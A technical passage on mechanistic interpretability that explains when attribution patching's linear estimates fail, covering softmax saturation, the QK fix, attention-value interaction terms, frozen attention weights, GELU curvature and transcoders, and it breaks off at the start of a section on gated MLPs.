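Lowering the first score alone moves nearly all of its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output hardly changes. Lowering the second score alone has the same effect. Lowering both reduces the output by a third, which is about 50 times the sum of the separate effects. Neither weight is near 0 or 1 in the base run, so checking for saturated weights wouldn't reveal this interaction.

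Whether this counts as an error in attribution patching depends on the patch. Replacing one key changes only one score, and the linear estimate correctly predicts a small effect. Nanda's defence, that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails, holds here. But replacing the query can lower both scores at once. Activation patching then measures the full drop of 0.330, while the linear estimate is 20 times too small.

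This effect is the subject of Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, who call it attention self-repair. They write $g_k$ for the slope of an output logit with respect to attention weight $k$, and express the slope with respect to a score as

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = p_j \sum_{k \ne j} p_k (g_j - g_k)$$

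where the metric $M$ is that logit. Each term compares two tokens. It is small if either weight is small or if both tokens push the logit equally hard. They then prove a bound for the case where all tokens with a weight above some threshold $\epsilon$ have the same $g$. For any of those tokens, the slope is at most $\epsilon\, p_j$ times the sum of the differences $|g_j - g_k|$ over the remaining tokens. It can therefore be close to zero even when $g_j$, the slope with respect to the weight itself, is large.

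To look for such cases in real models, Edin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 and took the 1% of attention weights with the largest product $g_j p_j$. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two tokens exceeded the threshold and their $g$ values had a standard deviation below 10% of their mean. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, a small Meta model, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

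The counts depend on thresholds chosen only to get a set of cases to plot. The cases were also selected because they already met the condition of the proof, so the experiment confirms that the mechanism operates in real models but is weaker evidence of how much it distorts a typical estimate. The paper's correction, GIM, assumes that interacting scores always change together. The paper acknowledges that this may be false for some patches, and it is clearly false for a patch to a single key.

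### Testing attribution patching on queries and keys

Kramár and colleagues ran the main test of how saturated attention affects attribution patching. They used models from Pythia, an open research family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each head and token position, they treated the query, key, value and head output as separate components, and they examined MLP neurons in separate experiments. Their metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token in the base run.

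Most of the experiments used a single pair of prompts, because finding the true effects meant patching every component individually. They chose three pairs:

- **Cities and countries:** The base prompt gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and the source prompt does the same for Beijing.
- **Names:** The base prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the source prompt has Ashley giving the drink.
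- **Random text:** The two prompts are unrelated fragments from a large text collection.

They also tested two larger sets, one of 120 pairs of name prompts and one of 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an". They used the random pair to check whether attribution patching needs carefully matched prompts, and the method was only somewhat less effective on that pair.

For the city pair in Pythia-12B, they ranked the attention components by true effect and by estimated effect. Many components with large true effects had low estimated ranks, and these false negatives were concentrated among queries and keys. For each query and key, they also measured the largest change that patching it caused in any attention weight. This change was large for many of the false negatives, which they took as a sign of saturation.

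The colours are fairly weak evidence for that, because a weight that moves from 0.3 to 0.7 would also show up as a large change, and the linear estimate approximates that change well. Their correction is better evidence, because it changes only how the estimate treats the softmax and it removed many of the false negatives.

### Recomputing the softmax

The correction, which they call the QK fix, runs the softmax exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the steps after it. For a patch to a query, let $p$ be the base weights and $p'$ the weights that the source query produces with the base keys. The new estimate is

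$$\hat\Delta_{QK} = (p' - p) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial p}$$

Ordinary attribution patching would use $J\,\delta_s$ in place of $p' - p$, where $\delta_s$ is the vector of score changes. When a key is patched, the same formula applies at each query position that can attend to the patched token, and the estimate is the sum over those positions.

In the first row of the earlier table, a score step of 8 increases the attention weight from 0.0067 to 0.953. Suppose that, according to the metric's slope, moving all of the head's attention to the token would raise the metric by 2. The ordinary estimate of the metric's change is then $0.053 \times 2 \approx 0.11$, and the corrected one is $0.946 \times 2 \approx 1.89$. Because the values stay fixed in a query or key patch, the corrected estimate uses the exact change in the head's output, and the remaining error comes from later steps in the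 network.

Queries are cheap to correct. Combining the source queries with the base keys costs about as much as the attention computation in one forward pass. Keys are harder, because a prompt of $T$ tokens has $T$ keys, each of which can affect up to $T$ query positions with up to $T$ weights each. Computing them all directly takes on the order of $T^3$ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ with the sigmoid formula:

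1. Multiply the base queries by the source keys to get every changed score.
2. Add the change in each score to the log-odds of its base weight, and convert the result back into a weight $p_t'$.
3. Get the change in the other weights from the fact that they keep their proportions:

$$p' - p = \frac{p_t' - p_t}{1 - p_t}\,(e_t - p)$$

Here $e_t$ is a vector with 1 at the patched token $t$ and 0 elsewhere. Computing the effect of each key-query pair on the metric then takes only a few operations, without recomputing the full row of weights. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

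In the ranking plot for the city pair, most of the improvement over ordinary attribution patching came from this correction. Their full method, AtP\*, adds a second correction, GradDrop, for effects that cancel between different paths through the network. For attention components averaged over many prompt pairs, they recommend the QK fix without GradDrop. They report the gain in terms of ranks and the number of forward passes needed to find the most important components, so the study doesn't establish how close the corrected estimates are to the true effect sizes.

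The QK fix applies only where the patch changes a query or key directly. A patch to the output of an early head also reaches the queries and keys of later heads through the residual stream, and the estimate still treats the softmax in those heads as linear. The correction can be extended to edges, but this takes more compute because each edge into a query or key can change the scores differently and so needs its own softmax calculation. For short prompts, this multiplies the main part of the compute by about $(T+1)/2$, or 7.5 for a prompt of 14 tokens.

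AtP\* also did notably worse on the name prompts when patching from the correct run into the corrupted one, and the paper gives no satisfactory explanation. Saturation in the patched head's own softmax can't be the reason, because the QK fix already computes that step exactly. Saturation in later heads is still a possible cause.

### Attention in later circuit tracing

The same problem affects methods that try to explain why a head attends to a particular token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) presents one such method, ACC++, and compares it with its predecessor, ACC. Given a head and a pair of tokens, both methods look for contributions from earlier components without which the head would not attend from one token to the other. ACC worked with the scores before the softmax and used a linear stand-in for attention. According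 to the paper, this brought spurious components into its results.

A contribution that adds 3 to every score raises the score under study by 3, but it doesn't change any attention weight. ACC++ evaluates the softmax over all the competing tokens instead of using one score alone. It removes the highest-ranked contributions one at a time and recalculates the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold.

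On the John and Mary task, the average number of components in a trace fell from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ also defines the candidate contributions more narrowly than ACC, so the smaller traces can't be attributed to the softmax calculation alone.

Saturation also affects patches to part of an activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* studies a method that learns a direction in the residual stream and copies only the component along it from the source run. At most sites inside the network, copying this component has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, and the extra effect comes mostly through attention weights. In one case, copying the component increases the attention to a site, while copying the whole activation does not change it.

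A saturated softmax can produce this result. If we ignore LayerNorm, a score is linear in the key, so the contributions of different parts of an activation add up. Suppose one part raises a token's score by 8 and the rest lowers it by 8. Copying the whole activation leaves the token's attention weight at 0.0067. Copying only the first part raises the weight to 0.953, while copying only the rest lowers it almost to zero, a change of −0.007. The linear estimates for the two parts are +0.053 and −0.053. Their sum is correctly zero, but the estimate for the first part is 18 times too small.

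## Multiplying values by attention weights

After the softmax, an attention head multiplies each token's value by the token's attention weight and adds up the results. With $A_j$ for the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ for its value, the head's output before the output matrix is

$$o = \sum_j A_j v_j$$

The product of attention weights and values is bilinear, so a linear estimate is exact for this step if only the weights or only the values change. The estimate is wrong when an intervention changes both a token's weight and its value.

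### The interaction term

For a single token, multiplying out the new product gives

$$(A + \Delta A)(v + \Delta v) - A v = \Delta A\, v + A\, \Delta v + \Delta A\, \Delta v$$

The linear estimate is the sum of the first two parts, and the last part is the interaction term. Suppose a patch raises a weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and the value from 1 to 3.

| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| New weight, old value: $\Delta A\, v$ | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
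| Old weight, new value: $A\, \Delta v$ | 0.1 × 2 | 0.2 |
| Interaction term: $\Delta A\, \Delta v$ | 0.8 × 2 | 1.6 |
| True change | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 | 2.6 |

The linear estimate is 1.0, or 38% of the true change. Most of the shortfall comes from scaling the change in value by the base weight of 0.1, when the head applies a weight of 0.9 to the new value.

The size of the error depends on the relative changes. If the weight grows by a fraction $r$ and the value by a fraction $s$, the linear estimate of the change in the product is $r + s$ times the original product, and the interaction term is $rs$ times it. The interaction term is 5% of the estimate when both grow by 10%, and 50% when both double. The relative error can be larger when the weight and value change in opposite directions, because the two linear terms may cancel. If the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the value falls from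 2 to 1, the estimated change is zero, but the product falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

A product has a constant second derivative, so averaging the estimates from both directions removes this error completely. In the first example, the estimate from the other end is −4.2. Reversing its sign and averaging it with 1.0 gives the true value, 2.6.

Over the whole head, the interaction term is $\sum_j \Delta A_j \Delta v_j$, so a token contributes only if both its weight and its value change. The changes in weight sum to zero, so shifting every value by the same vector adds nothing to this term.

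### The query-key product

The attention score multiplies two activations as well, and its change has the same form:

$$\Delta s = \frac{\Delta q\, k^\top + q\, \Delta k^\top + \Delta q\, \Delta k^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Suppose a query and key have one component each, and both rise from 1 to 3. Their score rises from 1 to 9, but the linear estimate is 5. The softmax can then enlarge this error. If the log-sum-exp of the other scores is 6, the true attention weight rises from 0.0067 to 0.953, while applying the exact softmax to the estimated score gives only 0.27.

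Patching the residual stream at one position rarely causes this problem in the next attention block. Later positions still have their old queries, so the only score with a new query and a new key is the patched position's attention to itself. The block then carries the change to other positions, so in later blocks the query and the key can both change for many scores.

### Which interventions change both factors

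| Patch | What changes in the head | Interaction between weights and values |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | Values | None |
| Attention weights only | Weights | None |
| Query or key only | Weights | None, but the softmax is still nonlinear |
| The head's output | Nothing before the output | None in this head |
| Residual stream before the block | Queries, keys and values | Yes |
| Output of an earlier head or MLP | Queries, keys and values, through the residual stream | Yes |
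| Output of an earlier head, into the value input only | Values | None |

The table covers only this head, and later layers can add more errors. Nanda recommends attribution patching for individual attention weights partly because each weight's immediate effect is just to scale a value vector. But the patched weights may no longer sum to 1. That could matter if the rest of the network relies on a constant part of the head's output, so he suggests rescaling the weights after the patch.

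Much of the interaction is absent for the John and Mary prompts because they are identical up to the second mention of a name. When a patch moves a head's attention from John to Mary, the values at those two positions are the same in both runs, so $\Delta v$ is zero there. Nanda's estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, but poor for the output of the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. This pattern isn't clear evidence for interaction terms, since a large patch to the residual stream also changes the normalisation scale.

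### Features that matter only together

Interaction terms matter most when a network uses a product as a logical AND. The heads that copy the name in the John and Mary task are one example. Nanda gives another, a prompt about Bill Gates, where "Bill" and "Gates" are informative only as a pair. He expects patching the early features of either token alone to do badly, but he expects patching the output of a neuron that responds to the full name to work, because the network has already combined the two tokens by then.

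Two features can also matter without interacting. In the John and Mary task, the network tracks the position of the repeated name and which name it is. According to Nanda, either feature is highly effective by itself, so a linear estimate can detect both.

Nanda's defence that activation patching also misses ANDs holds exactly when a single input to a pure product is patched, because the two methods always agree in that case. The direction of the patch determines whether they detect anything. In the table, AND is $xy$, OR is $x + y - xy$, and both inputs have the same base value.

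| Function | Base → source | One input: true effect | One input: estimate | Both inputs: true effect | Both inputs: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 → 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| OR | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OR | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Nanda describes this pattern for activation patching. Copying one input of an AND from the correct run into the corrupted run has no effect, while corrupting either input in the correct run destroys the answer. For an OR, copying either input restores the answer, while corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who suspects an AND can therefore swap the base and source runs before trying combinations of patches. Swapping doesn't help with a patch that changes both inputs, for which the linear estimate is wrong in every row.

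### Freezing the attention weights

If we hold the attention weights at their base-run values, $\Delta A$ is zero and the change in the head's output is exactly $A\,\Delta v$. Elhage and colleagues use this to split each head into two parts, leaving LayerNorm aside:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The query-key (QK) circuit, on the left, determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. The output-value (OV) circuit, on the right, determines what the head moves from $j$ to $i$ when $i$ attends to $j$.

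In a one-layer model without MLPs, each head multiplies the results of its two circuits, so the current token can change how strongly a head attends to an earlier word such as "keep", but it can't otherwise change that word's effect on the next token. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

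With frozen attention weights, each head is a fixed linear map of the residual stream. Two heads in sequence also form a linear map, with attention matrix $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. The MLP layers stay nonlinear, and so does LayerNorm unless we freeze its scale too. Nanda suggests freezing attention weights in attribution patching. In code, this means overwriting the weights with stored copies during the run, so no gradient flows back through them.

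However, freezing the attention weights removes $\Delta A\,v$ as well as the interaction term. In the first example of this section, the actual change is 2.6, the ordinary linear estimate is 1.0, and the estimate with frozen weights is 0.2. Freezing makes the remaining calculation exact, but that calculation no longer describes how the original network responds.

Freezing the attention weights can leave out the main mechanism. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This requires keys that contain information about the preceding token, which a head in an earlier layer supplies. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and they call the same kind of influence on queries and values Q-composition and V-composition. Only V-composition remains when the attention weights are frozen. In their two-layer model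 without MLPs, the induction heads relied on K-composition, while virtual attention heads, which result from V-composition, had little effect on the loss. A frozen induction head would still copy the right token on a given prompt, but it couldn't show why the head attended to that token. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

### Query-key attributions

Attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer on one prompt through interpretable features, also have this gap because they freeze attention weights to make the effects between features linear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". The graph had a strong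 edge from features on the first "Sally" to the output. This edge means that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word instead of another.

Their solution is to decompose the attention scores. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors, plus a bias and a leftover error. If $b_m$ are the parts at the query position and $c_n$ the parts at the key position, the score is

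$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \sum_n b_m W_Q W_K^\top c_n^\top$$

Each term is the contribution of one query-key pair, and the terms add up to the full score. With 100 parts on each side, there are 10,000 terms, which the researchers sort by size. They treat normalisation as linear in this step. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys need an adjusted formula. The researchers also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, so they know which heads' scores to decompose.

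For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name searched both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, only in the score calculation of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for an aunt. This required changing about 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they also froze the attention of the remaining heads, probably because those heads otherwise shift their attention to compensate.

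A question about bananas shows the product more clearly. The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when "red" replaces "yellow". The features on "banana" that fed into the answer varied somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. Different heads carried these features in the two prompts. What the paper calls concordance heads attended to "banana" when the colour was right, and discordance heads did so when it was wrong. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

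These experiments are good evidence that query-key pairs affect the model's answers, but they cover only a few chosen prompts and don't show how often the method finds a usable explanation. Unlike the ACC++ method, the decomposition also explains only the scores, not the attention weights computed from them. A token can get a large attention weight because other tokens have low scores, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for such cases by hand.

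### How much of an effect passes through the weights

*Whose Effect Is It?* measures what freezing removes across 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, three Pythia models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Many of the tasks test grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and others involve sentiment, facts about cities or the John and Mary problem. The metric is the logit of the source prompt's answer minus the logit of the base prompt's answer.

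The researchers compared whole-state patching with the learned directions from the previous section across 18,221 combinations of model, task, layer and part of the sentence. Whole-state patching copies the entire residual stream vector at one position. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains each learned direction so that the patch makes the model give the source answer.

They measured each patch twice, first normally and then with all attention weights from the patched location onwards frozen at their base-run values.

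| Effect, summed over locations | Share that freezing removes |
|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 0.10 |
| DAS | 0.39 |
| The part of the DAS effect beyond whole-state patching | 0.58 |
| DAS where whole-state patching has no significant effect | 0.75 |

A whole-state patch therefore has most of its effect by changing the information that heads move, and changes in where they attend contribute little on net. This is encouraging for frozen-weight methods, but 0.90 is a total for many locations, and the result may be poor at any one of them. The total also includes patches at the last position in late layers, where little or no attention remains to freeze. For patches in early layers, the share of the effect that remains when attention is frozen is probably lower.

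Most of the amount by which the DAS effect exceeds the whole-state patching effect passes through attention weights, but most of the total DAS effect doesn't. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". At "cherished" in layer 10, whole-state patching produced about 0.10 of the effect of changing the entire prompt, while DAS produced 0.86. Freezing the attention weights cut the DAS effect to 0.09. At "sweet" in layer 2, freezing them only cut the DAS effect from 0.31 to 0.30.

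Patching part of a vector can have a larger effect than patching all of it, even without a softmax. To first order, a whole-state patch changes the metric by $w \cdot \Delta$, where $w$ is the gradient and $\Delta$ is the change in the residual stream. Copying only the component along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. For $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 0)$, the whole patch changes the metric by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two vectors changes it by 1.207, because the remaining component, at right angles to that direction, contributes −0.207. Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that exclude a negative contribution. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect removed most of the excess.

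The same calculation applies to attention scores. If $a$ is the gradient of a score, patching along some direction can raise the score by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$ even when the whole patch leaves it unchanged. But a predictor based on this formula was no better than simpler ones at identifying where the DAS effect passed through attention weights.

The first-order theory also failed most clearly at attention weights. At 4,894 locations, DAS exceeded the largest effect that the theory allows for a single direction, and freezing removed 0.85 of the DAS effect there. For whole-state patches, the linear estimate was much more accurate when it used the gradient halfway between the base and source values. Its median was 1.01 to 1.03 times the true effect in each model, and it was closer than the ordinary base-run estimate at 79–86% of locations. A midpoint gradient is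 exact for a single product, so we would expect this improvement if products caused part of the error, but it would also reduce the error from any other smooth curve.

How much freezing matters depends on the task and the type of intervention. Freezing removed a median of 0.57–0.72 of the DAS effect per model on grammar tasks where a word like "ever" depends on an earlier "no" and on those where a question word stands for something missing later in the sentence. On subject-verb agreement, it removed only 0.16–0.26. *Whose Effect Is It?* also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who studied steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Freezing all attention scores made their steering of refusals only 8.83% less effective.

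## The MLP activation function: GELU and its successors

Freezing the attention weights makes attention heads linear, but the MLP layers still apply a nonlinear function to every neuron. In GPT-2 small that function is GELU, which is nearly straight at both ends and bends in the middle. A linear estimate works well when a neuron's input stays at one end, but it can fail completely when a patch moves the input across the bend.

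### The shape of GELU

GELU (short for Gaussian error linear unit) multiplies a pre-activation $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The product rule gives its slope, and differentiating again gives its curvature:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}''(z) = (2 - z^2)\,\varphi(z)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve, the density of the normal distribution. The function has three regions:

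- Below about −3, $\Phi(z)$ and $\varphi(z)$ are both tiny, so the output and the slope are close to zero.
- Between about −3 and 3, the curve dips to a minimum of −0.17 near $z = -0.75$ and then climbs. Its slope is 0.5 at zero and peaks at 1.13 near $z = 1.41$.
- Above about 3, $\Phi(z)$ is almost 1, so the output is close to $z$ itself and the slope is close to 1.

The table compares the true change in a neuron's output with the linear estimate, and with an estimate that adds the curvature term.

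| Step in $z$ | True change | Linear estimate | With curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 5 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| 0 → 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| −0.75 → 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| −3 → 2 | 1.96 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| 2 → −3 | −1.96 | −5.43 | −6.78 |

From −3 to 2, the linear estimate of the change in GELU has the wrong size and sign. GELU slopes slightly downwards at −3, towards its minimum, and the estimate extends that slope for five units. Adding the curvature term makes the estimate worse, because the curve also bends downwards at −3. From 2 to −3, the estimate has the right sign but is 2.8 times too large.

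The step from −0.75 fails for a different reason. The slope there is almost zero because the curve is near the bottom of its dip, but the curvature is strong, so a second-order correction recovers about two-thirds of the change. A slope near zero can mean either that a neuron is saturated or that it is at the bottom of the dip, and the correction helps only at the dip.

SiLU, which many newer models use, has a similar shape but replaces $\Phi(z)$ with the logistic function. Zhang and Wang calculate that its third derivative never exceeds about 0.31, compared with 0.78 for GELU, so its curvature changes more slowly. Its bend is also wider, and the curve still slopes noticeably downward at −3. A linear estimate using that slope gives a change of −0.44 from −3 to 2, while SiLU actually rises by 1.90.

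### Before or after the activation function

In activation patching, a researcher can patch a neuron before or after its activation function $g$ with the same effect. If the pre-activation changes from $z$ to $z'$, the network computes $g(z')$ and passes it on, just as if the researcher had set the neuron's output to $g(z')$ directly.

The linear estimates do differ. Let $w$ be the metric's slope with respect to the post-activation in the base run. Then

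$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{pre}} = w\,g'(z)\,(z' - z), \qquad \hat\Delta_{\mathrm{post}} = w\,\big(g(z') - g(z)\big)$$

For the step from −3 to 2 with $w = 1$, the pre-activation estimate is −0.06 and the post-activation estimate is 1.96. The post-activation estimate uses the true change in the neuron's output and treats only the later steps as linear. The QK fix does the same for the attention softmax, but the neuron's exact value requires no extra computation because the source run has already produced it.

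Kramár and colleagues patch post-activations for this reason. They note that patching before or after the activation function makes no difference in a real intervention, but patching after it makes the metric a more linear function of the patched value. When neuron effects are averaged over many prompt pairs, they recommend attribution patching without either of their corrections.

Zhang and Wang measured how much the choice matters. They replaced one token in each factual prompt with a random one and sampled 256 neurons per layer. They then compared the estimated and exact effects on the log probability of the right answer. They also tested their second-order correction, which adds the curvature of the whole network along the step.

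| Patched activation | Model | Median error, linear | Median error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Pre-activation | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pre-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Post-activation | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Post-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The correction removes 56–67% of the error for pre-activations but only 2–7% for post-activations, where there is little error to remove. Switching to post-activations works better than applying the correction. In both Pythia models, the uncorrected post-activation estimate is more than twice as accurate as the corrected pre-activation one, and the correction nearly triples the running time.

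These results fit poorly with the paper's main claim, which is that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component and not from the local nonlinearity. The pre-activation and post-activation estimates treat the later network identically. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{post}} - \hat\Delta_{\mathrm{pre}} = w\,\big(g(z') - g(z) - g'(z)(z' - z)\big)$$

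which is the error from linearising the activation function, scaled by $w$. If error falls from 35% to about 5% when this term drops out, most of the pre-activation error must come from the activation function. A smaller test in the same paper supports this reading. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the pre-activation estimate was still off by 33% when the metric was a raw logit, although the only nonlinear step after those neurons is the final LayerNorm.

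The paper's evidence against a local explanation is that the activation function's second derivative hardly correlates with the network's ($r = 0.04$), and that using it as a correction gives errors above 750%. However, the correction it describes, $\tfrac{1}{2}g''(z)\delta^2$, omits the factor $w$. By the chain rule, the local contribution to the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}w\,g''(z)\delta^2$. Without $w$, a neuron that barely affects the metric gets as large a correction as one that strongly affects it, so the correction's failure is weak evidence about where the error comes from. The claim that the error isn't local is more plausible for attention heads and post-activations, which don't feed directly into an activation function.

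Corrections for the attention softmax don't help much with pre-activations either. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error from 35.2% to 33.8%, and GIM reduced it to 31.4%. AtP\* is designed to avoid the problem by using post-activations, so this isn't a fair test of it.

Using post-activations removes the error only at the patched neuron. A patch to an attention head or the residual stream shifts the pre-activations of thousands of neurons in later layers, and the estimate still linearises all of them. GELU curves upwards between about −1.41 and 1.41, so for small steps in this range the estimate of a neuron's output is too low whether its pre-activation rises or falls. Some neurons raise the metric and others lower it, so these errors may partly cancel.

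### Linearising a whole MLP layer

The same approximation can show how an MLP layer computes a feature, a direction that a sparse autoencoder has found in the layer's output. Such a feature usually depends on a large number of neurons, too many to study one at a time. If $u$ is the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, written as a column, then linearising the layer at one input gives a matching direction $n$ in the layer's input:

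$$n = W_{\mathrm{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(g'(z)\big)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}\,u$$

If an autoencoder found the feature in the post-activations instead, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is not needed. Ignoring LayerNorm, the dot product of $n$ with an earlier component's output estimates how much that component contributes to the feature. The dot products of $n$ with the rows of the embedding matrix rank all tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly they should activate the feature.

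In 2024, researchers tried this on five features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, toy language models with one and two layers. One feature appeared to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. The ranking put that token first but also gave a high score to an unrelated Hindi character. When the researchers ran the model on a prompt containing that character, the feature did activate, though more weakly. They had not found this with the usual method of reading the examples that activate a feature most.

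Other checks went against the linear approximation:

- For a feature that responds to the "'t" in words like "doesn't", the estimate implied that attention contributed only about 0.34 in one example. Swapping in the attention output from a prompt where the feature was inactive changed the feature by 1.12. Part of the gap may come from the comparison, since the estimate measures contributions from zero and the swap measures them from another prompt.
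- In GELU-2L, the ranking gave the token "VERY" a high score for a feature that responds to quotation marks. The researchers gradually moved the MLP's input from the quotation mark towards "VERY". The feature rose at first, as predicted, and then fell.

The approximation was most reliable on inputs that strongly activated the feature. The researchers computed the direction $n$ for 48 examples of the GELU-2L feature and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 strongest examples, 0.31 among the 24 weakest, and 0.11 between the two groups. They also added first-layer features to the second MLP's input one at a time. The linear predictions matched the results well on a prompt that activated the feature strongly, but not on one that left it inactive.

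The formula for $n$ suggests why. Only the slopes $g'(z)$ depend on the input, and they are nearly 1 for neurons with $z$ well above zero and nearly 0 for those with $z$ well below it. Inputs that activate the same feature probably switch on many of the same neurons, and so share most of their slopes. An average of $n$ over strong examples is therefore a reasonable summary of what activates a feature, but a poor guide to what would activate it from an unrelated starting point.

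### Transcoders

We can't infer how the layer behaves in general from a direction calculated on one input. Suppose that on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. We can't tell from the slopes on that prompt whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer, but we can't recover from the average what happened on any one of them.

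Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), address this by replacing the MLP layer instead of linearising it. A transcoder is a second MLP that learns to produce the same output from the same input. It is much wider than the original and uses ReLU:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = f(x)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

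Training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs plus a penalty on the total activation:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty keeps most of the features $f_i$ at zero on any given token. A sparse autoencoder has the same structure but learns to reproduce its own input, so it describes the activations at one point in the network and does not simplify the MLP between two such points.

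Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. At the same token, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $k$ in a later layer is

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_k)$$

The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5, an activation of 2 in the earlier feature always adds 1 to the later feature's pre-activation. For a real MLP, the corresponding quantity depends on the slopes of all its neurons' activation functions, which change with the input.

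ReLU is still nonlinear, so although the dot product gives the right change in the later feature's pre-activation, a researcher has to add up all the contributions and apply ReLU to find out whether the feature becomes active. Transcoders therefore confine the MLP's nonlinearity to which features are active and how strongly.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the original layer with the transcoder and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, but the team had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

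To test whether the weights explain features, they tried to work out what some features respond to without reading any of the text that activates them. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the connections led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activates it confirmed this.

They also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. They kept only the transcoder features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 features, the model performed better than with the same number of the layer's own neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the whole transcoder performed worse than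 the original layer.

A transcoder removes one source of error from the linear estimate but adds another, which is the difference between its output and the MLP's. The loss on ordinary text measures this difference but doesn't show that the two respond alike to an intervention, which can produce activations that neither would normally receive. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain changes in where heads attend.

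### Gated MLPs

Many newer models use gated MLPs, which have two values for each neuron and multiply them:

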